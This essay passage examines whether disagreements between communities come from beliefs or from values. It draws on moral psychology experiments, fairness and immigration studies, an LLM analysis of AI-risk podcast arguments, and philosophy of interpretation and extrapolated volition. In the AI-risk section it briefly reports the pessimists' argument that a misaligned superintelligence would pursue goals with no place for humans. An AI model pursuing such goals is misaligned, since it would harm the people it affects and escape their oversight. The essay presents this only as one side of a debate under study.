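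They also ran an experiment in which 506 participants judged a banking executive who, leaving work as it gets dark, hurries past a homeless man who asks her for money. Participants who first wrote a few sentences about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm rated her behaviour 3.85 out of 7 for wrongness, compared with 4.34 in a control group that wrote nothing. Writing about the homeless man's vulnerability made no significant difference, perhaps because people already thought him very vulnerable.

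The experiment shows that thinking about vulnerability can change a judgement, but it is weaker evidence about what divides political camps. A woman alone near a car park at dusk has an obvious reason not to stop, and participants told to think about her vulnerability may simply have noticed that reason. They would then be excusing her because of a fact about that evening, without changing their general beliefs about who can be a victim.

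### Is "vulnerable" a belief or a valuation?

Womick and colleagues describe assumptions of vulnerability as nonmoral, informational assumptions in Turiel's sense. They stress this because they accuse a rival account, moral foundations theory, of explaining moral differences by moral differences. Moral foundations theory holds that liberals and conservatives rely to different degrees on separate moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Researchers using its questionnaire ask people for moral judgements and then use the answers to explain moral judgements.

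A similar complaint applies to some of the vulnerability items, because to mistreat people is to treat them wrongly. Suppose two Americans agree on how many people the border authorities detain, for how long and in what conditions, but only one thinks the detention is justified. Only the other would call it mistreatment and so have reason to rate immigrants as especially vulnerable to it. The rating would then predict the judgement because it already contains it. "Vulnerable to being harmed" is closer to a factual claim, but Womick and colleagues average the answers to all three items, and participants answered them so similarly that it is impossible to tell from the average which item is responsible for the results.

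Even the plainest item may combine a belief with a value. Someone who says that coral reefs are especially vulnerable may mean that damage is likely, or that it would be serious, which depends on how much they care about reefs. Such a rating resembles the ceiling in the vaccination example, which was a probability multiplied by a value. Two people could give the same rating for different reasons, or give different ratings while agreeing about the reefs' prospects.

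Disagreements about the flag and the Bible are the hardest to explain as purely factual. In the third study, 396 Americans rated how vulnerable and how alive various things were, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Target | Vulnerability | Aliveness |
|---|---|---|
| Baby and five-year-old child | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| American flag and Bible | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| Frying pan and block of concrete | 1.36 | 1.06 |

Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as both more vulnerable and more alive than liberals did. Womick and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is more than a metaphor. But in their statistical model, aliveness accounts for only about a quarter of the association between conservatism and seeing these objects as vulnerable (0.07 out of 0.26). Few people seem to think a flag has much of a mind. A conservative who calls it vulnerable may mean that people can desecrate it, and only someone who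 already holds the flag sacred would consider that wrong.

Haidt's participants and Womick's both judged the misuse of a flag, and the two teams' explanations are more similar than they seem. Someone in Recife who condemned cleaning a toilet with a flag may have thought that no person was hurt but that the flag, or the nation, was wronged. A question about people getting hurt would classify this as condemnation without harm, while Womick's items would classify it as condemnation of harm to something vulnerable. The teams could therefore agree about what the person thought and still classify it differently.

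Womick and colleagues can describe it their way because they treat harm as something people perceive intuitively. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since its defenders can always say that a person who condemns an apparently harmless act perceives some harm in it. Treating harm this way also weakens the link with factual disagreement. If people perceive harm because an act feels wrong to them, telling them that no harm occurred will not change their judgement, which is roughly what the interviewers found with the story about the siblings.

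The samples don't settle the question either. Haidt and colleagues found that the people who condemned acts they considered harmless were mostly outside elite universities, and especially in Brazil. All the studies by Womick and colleagues and by Stanley and colleagues were done in the United States, largely online, and in most of Womick's samples the most common qualification was a bachelor's degree. The studies that support the harm account therefore didn't include people like the Brazilian participants it fitted worst.

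Researchers could test this better by asking about vulnerability in terms that someone could check, such as how many undocumented immigrants out of 1,000 are assaulted each year, or what share of reefs will die by 2050. They could then give people the best available figures and ask for their moral judgements again. If liberals and conservatives gave different estimates, and their judgements converged once their estimates did, the disagreement would be factual. If they gave similar estimates and still disagreed about who was "especially vulnerable", they would be using the phrase to express concern.

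### Giving two countries the same facts

Americans tolerate more economic inequality than Scandinavians do. They are also more likely to believe that income reflects effort. If this difference in belief fully explained the difference in tolerance, the two populations could have identical views of fairness and still vote for very different taxes.

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden removed differences in belief from the comparison. They recruited about 2,000 people from the general populations of the United States and Norway and told each about two workers who had done a job online. One worker stood to receive six dollars and the other nothing, and the participant decided whether to redistribute the money.

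Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the worker who would get the money. Others learned that the money would go to the more productive worker. A third group also learned that a lottery had picked the worker, but in their version redistribution took more from one worker than it gave to the other. In each version, Americans and Norwegians had the same information about where the inequality came from.

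The Americans still accepted considerably more inequality. People in both countries accepted much more of it when it reflected productivity than when it reflected luck, and the cost of redistribution made little difference in either. So the two populations roughly agreed about efficiency but differed over what is fair.

The researchers described the difference using three types of fairness view. *Egalitarians* equalise payments and *libertarians* leave them alone, whatever the source of the inequality. *Meritocrats* equalise differences due to luck but accept those due to productivity. Each participant made only one decision, so the researchers could not classify individuals. Instead, they estimated the size of each group by comparing the versions. If 60% of people in a country gave more to the more productive worker and 20% gave more to the lottery winner, then about 40% were meritocrats.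 Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries. The United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

Of the studies in this section, this one gives the strongest evidence that two communities differ in values, because the fact in dispute was simple and the experimenters controlled it. Somebody who knows that a lottery decided the payments cannot think that the winner worked harder. But the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement about taxes comes from values, because voters can't be sure why their neighbours are rich. Differences in values and differences in beliefs may both matter a great deal in that disagreement.

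The participants may also have brought habits from home. An American who thinks that pay usually reflects effort might have got used to leaving it alone, and might do so even in the rare case where it plainly reflects luck. So a value measured with the facts held fixed can still have been shaped by an earlier belief. The experiment shows what people in each country think is fair now, but not what they would think after a lifetime of believing something else.

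### Correcting a belief that people get wrong

Almås and colleagues could control the facts because they had created the situation. Researchers who study opinions about a real society have to start with what people already believe, which is often far from the truth. In *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed more than 20,000 people born in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country, people greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. In the United States, the average guess was that legal immigrants made up 36% of the population, but the real figure was about 10%. People also thought that immigrants were less educated, more often unemployed and more dependent on government transfers than they really were.

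These errors could affect support for redistribution, because people may oppose generous benefits if they think the money goes to poor newcomers. The researchers first tested whether thinking about immigrants changes that support, by randomly varying whether people answered questions about immigrants before or after questions about redistribution. Those who answered the immigrant questions first supported less redistribution.

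They then showed some respondents the true number of immigrants, and others where immigrants really came from. Neither increased support for redistribution. The figures seem to have worked mainly as another reminder of immigration, which lowered support. A third group saw a story about a day in the life of a hard-working immigrant, which was somewhat more effective.

The experiment doesn't establish that opposition to redistribution rests on values. Learning that immigrants are 10% of the population doesn't tell people whether immigrants claim benefits, so someone who opposes redistribution because of what they believe about claimants has no reason to change their mind. In the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, the correct figures removed much of the gap, but those figures corrected a belief on which the employers' profits depended. When a correction has no effect, researchers may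 have corrected a belief that wasn't the reason for people's position.

The story's success is also hard to explain if the disagreement is simply about facts. One person's working day is very weak evidence about millions of people, so anyone updating their beliefs in proportion to the evidence should have responded more to the national figures. Alesina and colleagues conclude that salience and narratives shape views of immigration more deeply than hard facts do. The story may have changed what people believed about immigrants' effort or how warmly they felt towards immigrants, and the researchers' measure of support for redistribution would be the same in either case.

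### Taking arguments about AI risk apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses existing public statements instead of recruiting participants for an experiment. It analyses what guests said about the risks of artificial intelligence on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, in 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises that supported them, and a third model reconciled the results. The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and evaluations (claims about what is desirable). This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with four to seven premises each.

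The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists on three topics: whether AI threatens human existence, what it will do to jobs, and what artificial companions will do to human relationships. For each pair of arguments, they used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and picked out the *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

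For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI's risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, the two disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a society with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

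The table shows the average share of root disagreements of each type. The share in brackets is what we would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
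| Companionship | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The rest are definitions. Koçak and colleagues describe the 33.4% for companionship as a share of all the disagreements they found, root or not.)

Koçak and colleagues say that the two sides rarely disagree about facts, by which they mean current facts. A world model also includes forecasts and causal claims. If we count these, about 85% of the root disagreements on existential risk are about what is or will be true, compared with about 93% for jobs and 60% for companionship.

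Many of these disagreements are between world models with different structures. When the researchers grouped the causal arguments on existential risk, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied that there was no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. These groups disagree about what kind of thing an AI system is, so their differences can't be reduced to a single probability.

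Values featured about three times as much in the debate about companionship as in the one on existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes a chatbot companion, said that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, said that real human interaction is preferable. He did not dispute her evidence that people felt less lonely, but he doubted whether feeling less lonely with an artificial partner was the good that mattered. Across the whole companionship topic, evaluations and definitions caused more disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, neither excess was statistically significant. Causal claims were still the largest category, so it would be less safe to conclude that the debate was mainly about values.

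Opponents on companionship also contradicted each other less often than opponents on existential risk. About 26% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on companionship were incompatible, compared with 82% on existential risk, so a single person could have agreed with both conclusions in most of the companionship pairs.

### What a count of premises can miss

The podcast's guests are mostly experts or people close to the field, and one host chose them and asked the questions. People who would speak about values elsewhere may make technical arguments to an audience that talks about technology. Koçak and colleagues also say that they study the reasons people express, which may not be what led those people to their opinions.

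Speakers often leave their values unsaid. The models classified 42.5% of the evaluative premises in these arguments as implicit, compared with about 9% of the claims about current facts. They filled the gaps by assuming that each speaker was coherent and inferring what else the speaker would have to accept for the conclusion to follow. This is also preference inference, with arguments as the data. For example, if a guest says that AI will cause unemployment and that this is alarming, the model supplies the premise that unemployment is bad. If the guest cares instead about inequality, or about people losing their purpose in life, that premise is wrong, and a disagreement over values with the next guest may go unrecorded. This error would be most common with speakers whose values were unusual.

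Two human reviewers examined 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had reservations about only four. This supports the extraction more than the later, harder judgements about which disagreements are roots. Koçak and colleagues also point to an earlier project in which experts with opposing views of AI risk worked together for months, with every opportunity to state their values. That project also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. Agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence than either result alone, though both projects studied much the same kind of people.

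The question the guests were answering also matters. Whether AI threatens human existence is a question about what will happen, and almost nobody on either side favours extinction. People who agreed on the probability could still disagree about what to do, for example about how much medical progress to give up to reduce the danger. An analysis of arguments for and against pausing AI development might find more disagreements rooted in values, even with the same speakers and models.

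A share of root disagreements also doesn't measure how much each one matters. The models found four roots in the disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio over jobs. Two were causal (whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help) and two were evaluative (whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether it calls for urgent action even if it is beneficial on average). Evidence that settled both causal questions would resolve half the roots, but it might either end the argument or leave the two men as far apart on policy as before.

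### Topic and method

Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to three topics, so the differences between topics are unlikely to come from the method. They suggest that disagreements are mostly factual where everyone fears the same outcome, and involve values more where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Almås and colleagues' result fits this pattern. Nobody in their experiment was mistaken about the lottery, and the remaining disagreement was about what payment would be fair.

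The research on harmless wrongs is the reverse case because it applies several methods to one topic. Haidt and colleagues stipulated that nobody was harmed and found that beliefs about harm did not explain people's condemnation well. Stanley and colleagues asked about risk instead and found that beliefs explained some of the condemnation. Womick and colleagues asked about vulnerability and found a disagreement that they described as factual. Part of the dispute is therefore about which answers to count as beliefs.

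Methods that try to change beliefs differ more predictably. Asking people to suppose a fact will tend to make beliefs look more important than correcting them does, because everyone can suppose something but not everyone is persuaded. If 100 people in a town refuse a vaccine, 70 might say they would take it when asked to imagine that it is safe, but only 10 might take it after reading the results of a large trial. Most of the refusal looks factual from the first figure, and hardly any of it does from the second. The other 60 may not have believed the trial, or may have been wrong about what they would do if they did.

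## Does the line between beliefs and values hold across world models?

Some people who read the results of a vaccine trial and stay unconvinced have good reason to doubt the researchers. Others may resist the conclusion because everyone they respect refuses the vaccine. Their wish to stay in good standing with friends and family, which is a value, has then helped to form a belief. This is a problem for the methods described so far, which treat beliefs and values as separate quantities that are merely hard to measure.

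### Beliefs that suit the believer

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators use the term *cultural cognition* for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their values. They measure these values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) argued in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* that these values influence even what people think scientists agree about. In their experiment, people were more willing to accept a scientist as an expert if his conclusion fit their values.

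Kahan explains this by incentives. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that citizen no harm. But someone whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even a job. Skilled reasoners face the same incentives and are better at finding arguments for the conclusion they need. If Kahan is right, they should be at least as biased as everyone else on questions that divide social groups.

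Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Each person saw a small table of results from a fictional study of either a cream for skin rashes or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 220 of 300 people who used the cream got better, as did 110 of 130 who did not use it. The cream made matters worse, because 73% of users improved, compared with 85% of the others. But someone who noticed only that most users improved, or that more users than non-users improved, would conclude that the cream worked. The researchers chose figures for which both shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the right answer.

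Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream problem, people who scored well on a numeracy test did better, and their politics made no difference. On the handgun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The researchers estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their side than if it suited the other. For people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

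Later studies have mostly confirmed that politics affects how people read such tables, but not that it affects skilled reasoners more. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning in general but could not replicate the effect of numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, showed figures about immigration to 746 Western Europeans and also found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. An Australian team did replicate the original result. Kahan and Peters argued that the failed replications might be due to small, unrepresentative samples.

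*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) answered that objection by testing 2,355 people on five topics, including gun control, health care and taxation. The participants came from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original authors had agreed was suitable. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control the pattern was reversed, with a political gap of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, though that contrast was not statistically significant.

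Prior beliefs, as well as political loyalty, could explain some or all of the remaining 9.3 points. Someone who already thinks that gun bans cut crime has reason to suspect they've miscalculated when a table seems to show the opposite. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, the effect of politics fell only to 8.1 points. A few survey answers may not capture everything a person believed, but some of the effect does seem to come from what people want to be true, or want to be seen to think.

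Some apparent cases of motivated belief may be errors of measurement. Tsakas points out that experimenters usually study such beliefs where people have a stake in the answer, which is where bets and paid forecasts mislead. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think each side has a 50% chance of winning the next election, and a dollar is worth twice as much to each of them if their own side wins. Under the payment scheme that gave the paralysed man's wife a reason to misreport, each would do best to report a 67% chance that their own side will win. An experimenter would then record a 33-point disagreement, even though the two hold the same belief. Tsakas doesn't deny that self-serving beliefs exist, and he proposes his proxies to separate them from this distortion.

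### Whether the belief responds to information

A value can cause a belief and still be distinct from it. A father may overestimate the danger of the local swimming pool partly because he dreads losing his daughter. If he learns that the pool has a lifeguard, he may lower his estimate and let her swim, but he will love her no less. Bohren and colleagues relied on this difference in how beliefs and values respond to information when they gave employers the true test scores.

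Beliefs about contested subjects can respond in the same way. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), participants read that either 97% or 63% of scientists agreed about climate change or genetically modified food. Participants' own beliefs shifted with how much agreement they perceived.

People may also keep a belief despite new evidence because they distrust the source, as the Cumbrian farmers did. Suppose a woman gives a vaccine a 20% chance of being safe, then reads an agency's report that a trial found no harm. If she thinks this result is nine times as likely when a vaccine is safe as when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 69%. If she thinks the agency would have published the same result whether or not the vaccine was safe, her estimate stays at 20%. In both cases she has reasoned correctly from what she believes about the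 agency, but her values may have determined which agencies she trusts, if the 2011 experiment is right.

The test also fails when people hold or profess a belief to belong. If a man rejects a vaccine so that his friends won't think him disloyal, news about the vaccine gives him little reason to change his mind. He might change it quickly if his friends changed theirs, but so would a man who simply thought his friends were well informed. Offering each man a vaccination in secret can help to tell them apart. The man who fears only for his reputation has reason to accept, while the man who trusts his friends' judgement still thinks the vaccine is dangerous.

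The value that shapes such a belief need not be the one in dispute. Kahan argues that people's beliefs are shaped by their wish to keep their place in a group, which liberals and conservatives may feel equally strongly. If a preference learner attributed the two sides' answers about handguns to different feelings about safety or liberty, it could therefore infer a difference in values where the relevant value was the same.

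### Values about things that may not exist

The father, his daughter and the lifeguard all agree there is a pool. But many communities care about things that others do not think exist, such as the peace of their ancestors, or would describe quite differently, such as the purity of a river or the integrity of an ecosystem.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People infer happiness, and even trees, from what reaches their eyes and ears, so in a statistical model of a person these are *latent variables*, quantities that are in the model but not in the data. Wentworth argues that what people value is mostly a function of such variables. Someone who cares whether strangers are happy wants them to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. Someone who cares whether ghosts are happy likewise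 wants the ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this person.

The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model. This seems feasible for trees, because they form a pattern that anyone studying the world would notice, and examining one tells you something about the rest. But a person's variable for ghosts may correspond to nothing. Wentworth concludes that an AI system trying to help may make wrong predictions if it plans with the person's own model, but if it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it.

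Purity falls somewhere between trees and ghosts. Suppose people bathe in a sacred river that carries sewage, and say they care about its purity. A learner that equates purity with a low bacteria count will infer either that they are indifferent to purity or that they don't know about the sewage. But they may know about the sewage and use "purity" to mean something that doesn't depend on the result of a laboratory test.

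The same difficulty arises in Savage's method before anyone makes a choice, because the analyst first has to list the outcomes. Two communities have the same values if they rank and space the same outcomes in the same way, so the analyst needs one list that makes sense to both. If only one community's list includes "the ancestors are distressed", the analyst has no utility from the other community to compare with the first.

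### One choice described in two ways

Suppose a government offers two villages, Corrie and Dalby, a road each. Each road is worth 5 to its village but would require moving the village's graves. Corrie refuses and Dalby accepts. An analyst varies the terms and finds that Corrie acts as though moving the graves would be a loss of 8, and Dalby as though it would be a loss of 1.

One analyst lists "graves moved" as an outcome. Everyone in both villages knows that the road would move the graves, so the analyst concludes that the villages agree on the facts and that Corrie cares eight times as much. A second analyst lists "ancestors distressed" as an outcome, gives it a value of −10 in both villages, and concludes that the villages disagree about how likely it is.

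| Outcome on the analyst's list | Corrie's belief and value | Dalby's belief and value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves moved | Certain, −8 | Certain, −1 | Same beliefs, different values |
| Ancestors distressed | 0.8, −10 | 0.1, −10 | Different beliefs, same values |

Both descriptions fit every choice about the road because the value of a broadly described outcome is the average of the values of the more precise outcomes it might turn out to be, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Moving the graves is worth −8 to Corrie because it has an 80% chance of being worth −10 and a 20% chance of being worth 0. The first analyst's "value" therefore includes a belief. The second analyst's may too, since someone could ask why Corrie thinks the ancestors' distress matters.

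The two descriptions predict different behaviour once something changes within Corrie's world model. This is the best reply to the view that whether the villages share values is only a matter of how analysts describe them. Suppose Corrie's elders perform a rite and announce that the ancestors have agreed to move, and the villagers now put the chance of distress at 0.1. The second analyst expects them to accept the road, because their expected loss has fallen to 1. The first analyst expects them to refuse, because the road would still move the graves.

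If Corrie accepts, the first analyst could save the theory by listing "graves moved without consent" as a separate outcome. But that concedes that consent matters to the villagers, and the analyst would then have to find out why. Someone can think of this test only if they know that Corrie's world model includes ancestors and what the village counts as evidence about them. Language models are trained on a lot of text about ancestors, so the word is unlikely to be missing, but the learner still has to find out how this village uses it.

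The claim about Dalby is weaker. If its people were certain that the dead feel nothing, their choices would be the same whether they valued the ancestors' peace at 10 or at 0. To find out which, someone would have to ask them how bad it would be if the dead could suffer, and people don't always know how they would feel about things they think impossible.

A learner that has identified Corrie's values correctly must still decide what to do about them if its own model contains no ancestors. Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the problem's name, suggested in a comment that people have long experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist. He thinks an AI system should learn how people would, on reflection, endorse handling such discoveries, rather than impose a translation from outside. He adds that people have reason to want a system to plan with beliefs they trust, because a plan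 that rests on a claim they reject looks reckless to them however well it serves their values. But members of Corrie might disagree about what they would endorse. One might say that the graves no longer matter without ancestors, and another that the village should keep honouring its dead.

### Interpreting beliefs and desires together

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could work out a person's beliefs before their desires, or the reverse. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he imagined an interpreter who hears a completely unfamiliar language. If a man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near him, the interpreter concludes that the words mean "it is raining". To do so, the interpreter must assume that the man is usually right about the weather, because if he might be wrong every time, his words could mean almost anything.

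Davidson compared this with a problem in decision theory that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey tackled in the 1920s. Ramsey started with an event that a person does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between "tea if heads, coffee if tails" and the reverse. She must then think that heads and tails are equally likely. If she values cocoa the same as either bet, its value to her is halfway between those of tea and coffee. After measuring how much she values different outcomes, an interpreter can use her choices among other bets to infer how likely she thinks other events are.

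No such trick exists for a stranger's language, so Davidson's interpreter relies on a *principle of charity*, assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right. Davidson argued that a mistake makes sense only against a background of true beliefs. The worshippers of Hadkai Mata and an epidemiologist can disagree about what causes rabies because they agree about much else, including that dogs bite people and that some of those people die. If they agreed about none of this, there would be no reason to think they were both talking about rabies.

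Charity serves much the same purpose as the identifying assumption of rational expectations. But econometricians usually think that people have definite expectations, which the assumption may get wrong, whereas Davidson held that a person has whatever attitudes the best overall interpretation attributes to them. On his view, if two interpretations fit everything equally well, there is no further fact about which is right, just as there is no fact about whether the temperature is really in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That comparison is hard to accept in the case of Corrie and Dalby, because the choice of interpretation affects what a government does, while the choice of temperature scale doesn't affect how people dress. A government that thinks Corrie is misinformed will send an expert, and one that thinks Corrie has different values will look for another route.

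### Charity towards a whole community

An interpreter from Dalby who wants to be charitable to Corrie can maximise agreement in either beliefs or values. To maximise agreement in beliefs, the interpreter assumes that Corrie's people, like Dalby's, see a 0.1 chance that moving the graves would distress the ancestors. Since Corrie's people act as though moving the graves had an expected value of −8, they must then value that distress at −80, and they would be well informed but fanatical. To maximise agreement in values, the interpreter assumes that they value the distress at −10, as Dalby's people do, and put its probability at 0.8. They would then be reasonable people who are wrong about the dead.

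Davidson later argued that interpreters must find broad agreement in values as well as in beliefs. His principle doesn't settle which to give up when they can't have both. Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, proposed a *principle of humanity* in 1973, under which interpreters attribute the beliefs and desires they might have had in the other person's place. This favours the second reading if people in Corrie grew up hearing about the ancestors from elders they had good reason to trust. In another village, local history might better explain an unusual value. Either way, the interpreter needs to know about the village's past, which a list of its choices won't provide.

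Members of a community can also hold different beliefs. If four-fifths of Corrie's villagers are sure that the ancestors would be distressed and the rest are sure that they would not be, then a probability of 0.8 describes no villager's belief. An interpreter who pooled everything the villagers said would find contradictions, although each villager might be consistent.

Defenders of the distinction reply that beliefs and values each affect many decisions besides the one in dispute. Suppose people in Corrie think that distressed ancestors blight the harvest, and that the harvest makes up 5 of the 10 they would lose if the ancestors were distressed. One spring a flood disturbs the graves. A household loses 2 by storing grain, but avoids losing the 5 if the harvest fails. Households that put the chance of distress at 0.8 will store grain, since 0.8 × 5 is 4, which is more than 2, while those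 that put it at 0.1 won't, since 0.1 × 5 is 0.5. If the villagers store grain, that counts against the reading on which they share Dalby's beliefs, however much horror it ascribes to them.

The 0.1 isn't strictly refuted, because the interpreter could apply the same rescaling as with the farmer and her drought insurance. The interpreter would suppose that everything, including grain, is worth eight times as much to the villagers if the ancestors are distressed, and correspondingly less if they are at peace. To rule this out, the interpreter has to assume that a bag of grain matters about as much to a hungry family whatever the ancestors feel. This is still a charitable assumption, but it is about hunger, and it is much easier to defend than assuming that the two villages agree about the dead.

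This reply is weaker when a belief has little bearing on the rest of life. If distressed ancestors have no noticeable effect on the living, households have no reason to store grain and no other choice depends on whether the ancestors are distressed, so the interpreter can only ask the villagers. Corrie's word for what would happen to the ancestors might translate as "distressed" or "dishonoured". People in Dalby could agree that digging up a grave dishonours the dead, so an interpreter who maximises agreement in beliefs will choose "dishonoured" and conclude that Corrie cares more about honour. One who chooses "distressed" will report a disagreement about the facts. The interpreter could learn more by asking whether moving the graves would be just as bad if the dead could not notice. Villagers who say yes probably mean something closer to "dishonoured", but some may answer that the dead obviously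 do notice and refuse to imagine otherwise.

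## Would communities that shared the facts want the same things?

If Corrie's villagers came to share Dalby's view of the dead, they might accept the road, or they might still refuse it for the sake of the graves. Some philosophers define a person's good by what that person would want once their factual beliefs were corrected. A bolder claim is that such corrections would lead different communities to want much the same things.

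### What people would want if they knew more

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988) points out that Brandt did not claim his definition of "good" was what people ordinarily mean by the word.

Peter Railton added an adviser in *Moral Realism* (1986). In a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, he imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and full information about himself and his circumstances, which turns him into A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but would want a newcomer to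 carry one.

These *full-information accounts* define what is good for each person separately, and they don't imply that everyone's adviser would give the same advice. Railton himself doubts that one kind of life would suit every individual or that one set of norms would suit every society.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B.

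*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this from learning one fact to learning a great deal. It is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had matured together. A powerful AI system would act on the wishes that cohere across people. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

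He doesn't assume that people's wishes will cohere. If they turn out too unpredictable or contradictory, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

The claim that communities would want the same things if they shared the facts is therefore a further prediction. We can check it for the three vaccine communities because we know their values.

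| Belief about an outbreak | Highest cost accepted by A, B and C | Who accepts at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) | 5, 1 and 5 | A and C |
| All believe 0.5 | 5, 5 and 25 | All three |
| All believe 0.1 | 1, 1 and 5 | Only C |

If the real chance is 0.5, learning it makes the communities agree at this price. They would still disagree at a price of 10, which only C would pay. If the real chance is 0.1, learning it makes A and C disagree. So communities may still have different values even if they agree after an information campaign. If they start to disagree after one, they may have lost a false belief that hid a difference in values they already had.

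### Does the informed self speak for the actual one?

The table changes p but not b. Likewise, Fred still wants the diamond after he learns where it is. But full-information accounts require people to know much more than this, and that knowledge could change what they value.

Rosati (1995) calls the views of Rawls, Brandt and Railton "Ideal Advisor" accounts. The advisor knows what it would be like to live each of the lives open to a person, and comes to want the actual person to pursue one of them. According to Murphy (1999), Rosati objects that learning all this would change the person so much that her new desires would have no authority over her actual self.

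Suppose a woman from Corrie learns exactly what growing up in Dalby, and in a dozen foreign cities, would have felt like. If she then stops caring about the graves, she may have corrected a mistake, or she may have become a person with different concerns. A defender could reply that ordinary education also transforms people, and that most of them trust their judgement more afterwards. But people with a very different education would trust theirs too. If enough shared experience made everyone alike, they would all want the same things, and we would learn little from that about what Corrie's villagers value now.

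Yudkowsky defines the *distance* of an extrapolation as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. He would give distant future selves a strong power to say "stop" and much less power to demand something that people today cannot understand. The distance would be short for convincing community B that an outbreak is likely, but might be long for convincing Corrie that it has no ancestors to protect.

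### Disagreement that might survive the facts

Railton sets out a familiar argument against convergence, which he illustrates with a remark by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On this view, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Two people with different ultimate values could therefore keep them whatever the evidence, and neither would be irrational.

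Railton replies that the argument proves too much, because it applies to science as well. People also form beliefs to serve their goals, so what it is rational for them to believe depends partly on what they want, and evidence alone could not force two people to agree. He therefore distinguishes whether a person has reason to hold a belief from whether the belief is warranted, which may depend on the reliability of the process that produced it. A man who rejects a vaccine to keep his friends may be acting rationally even though his belief about the vaccine is unwarranted.

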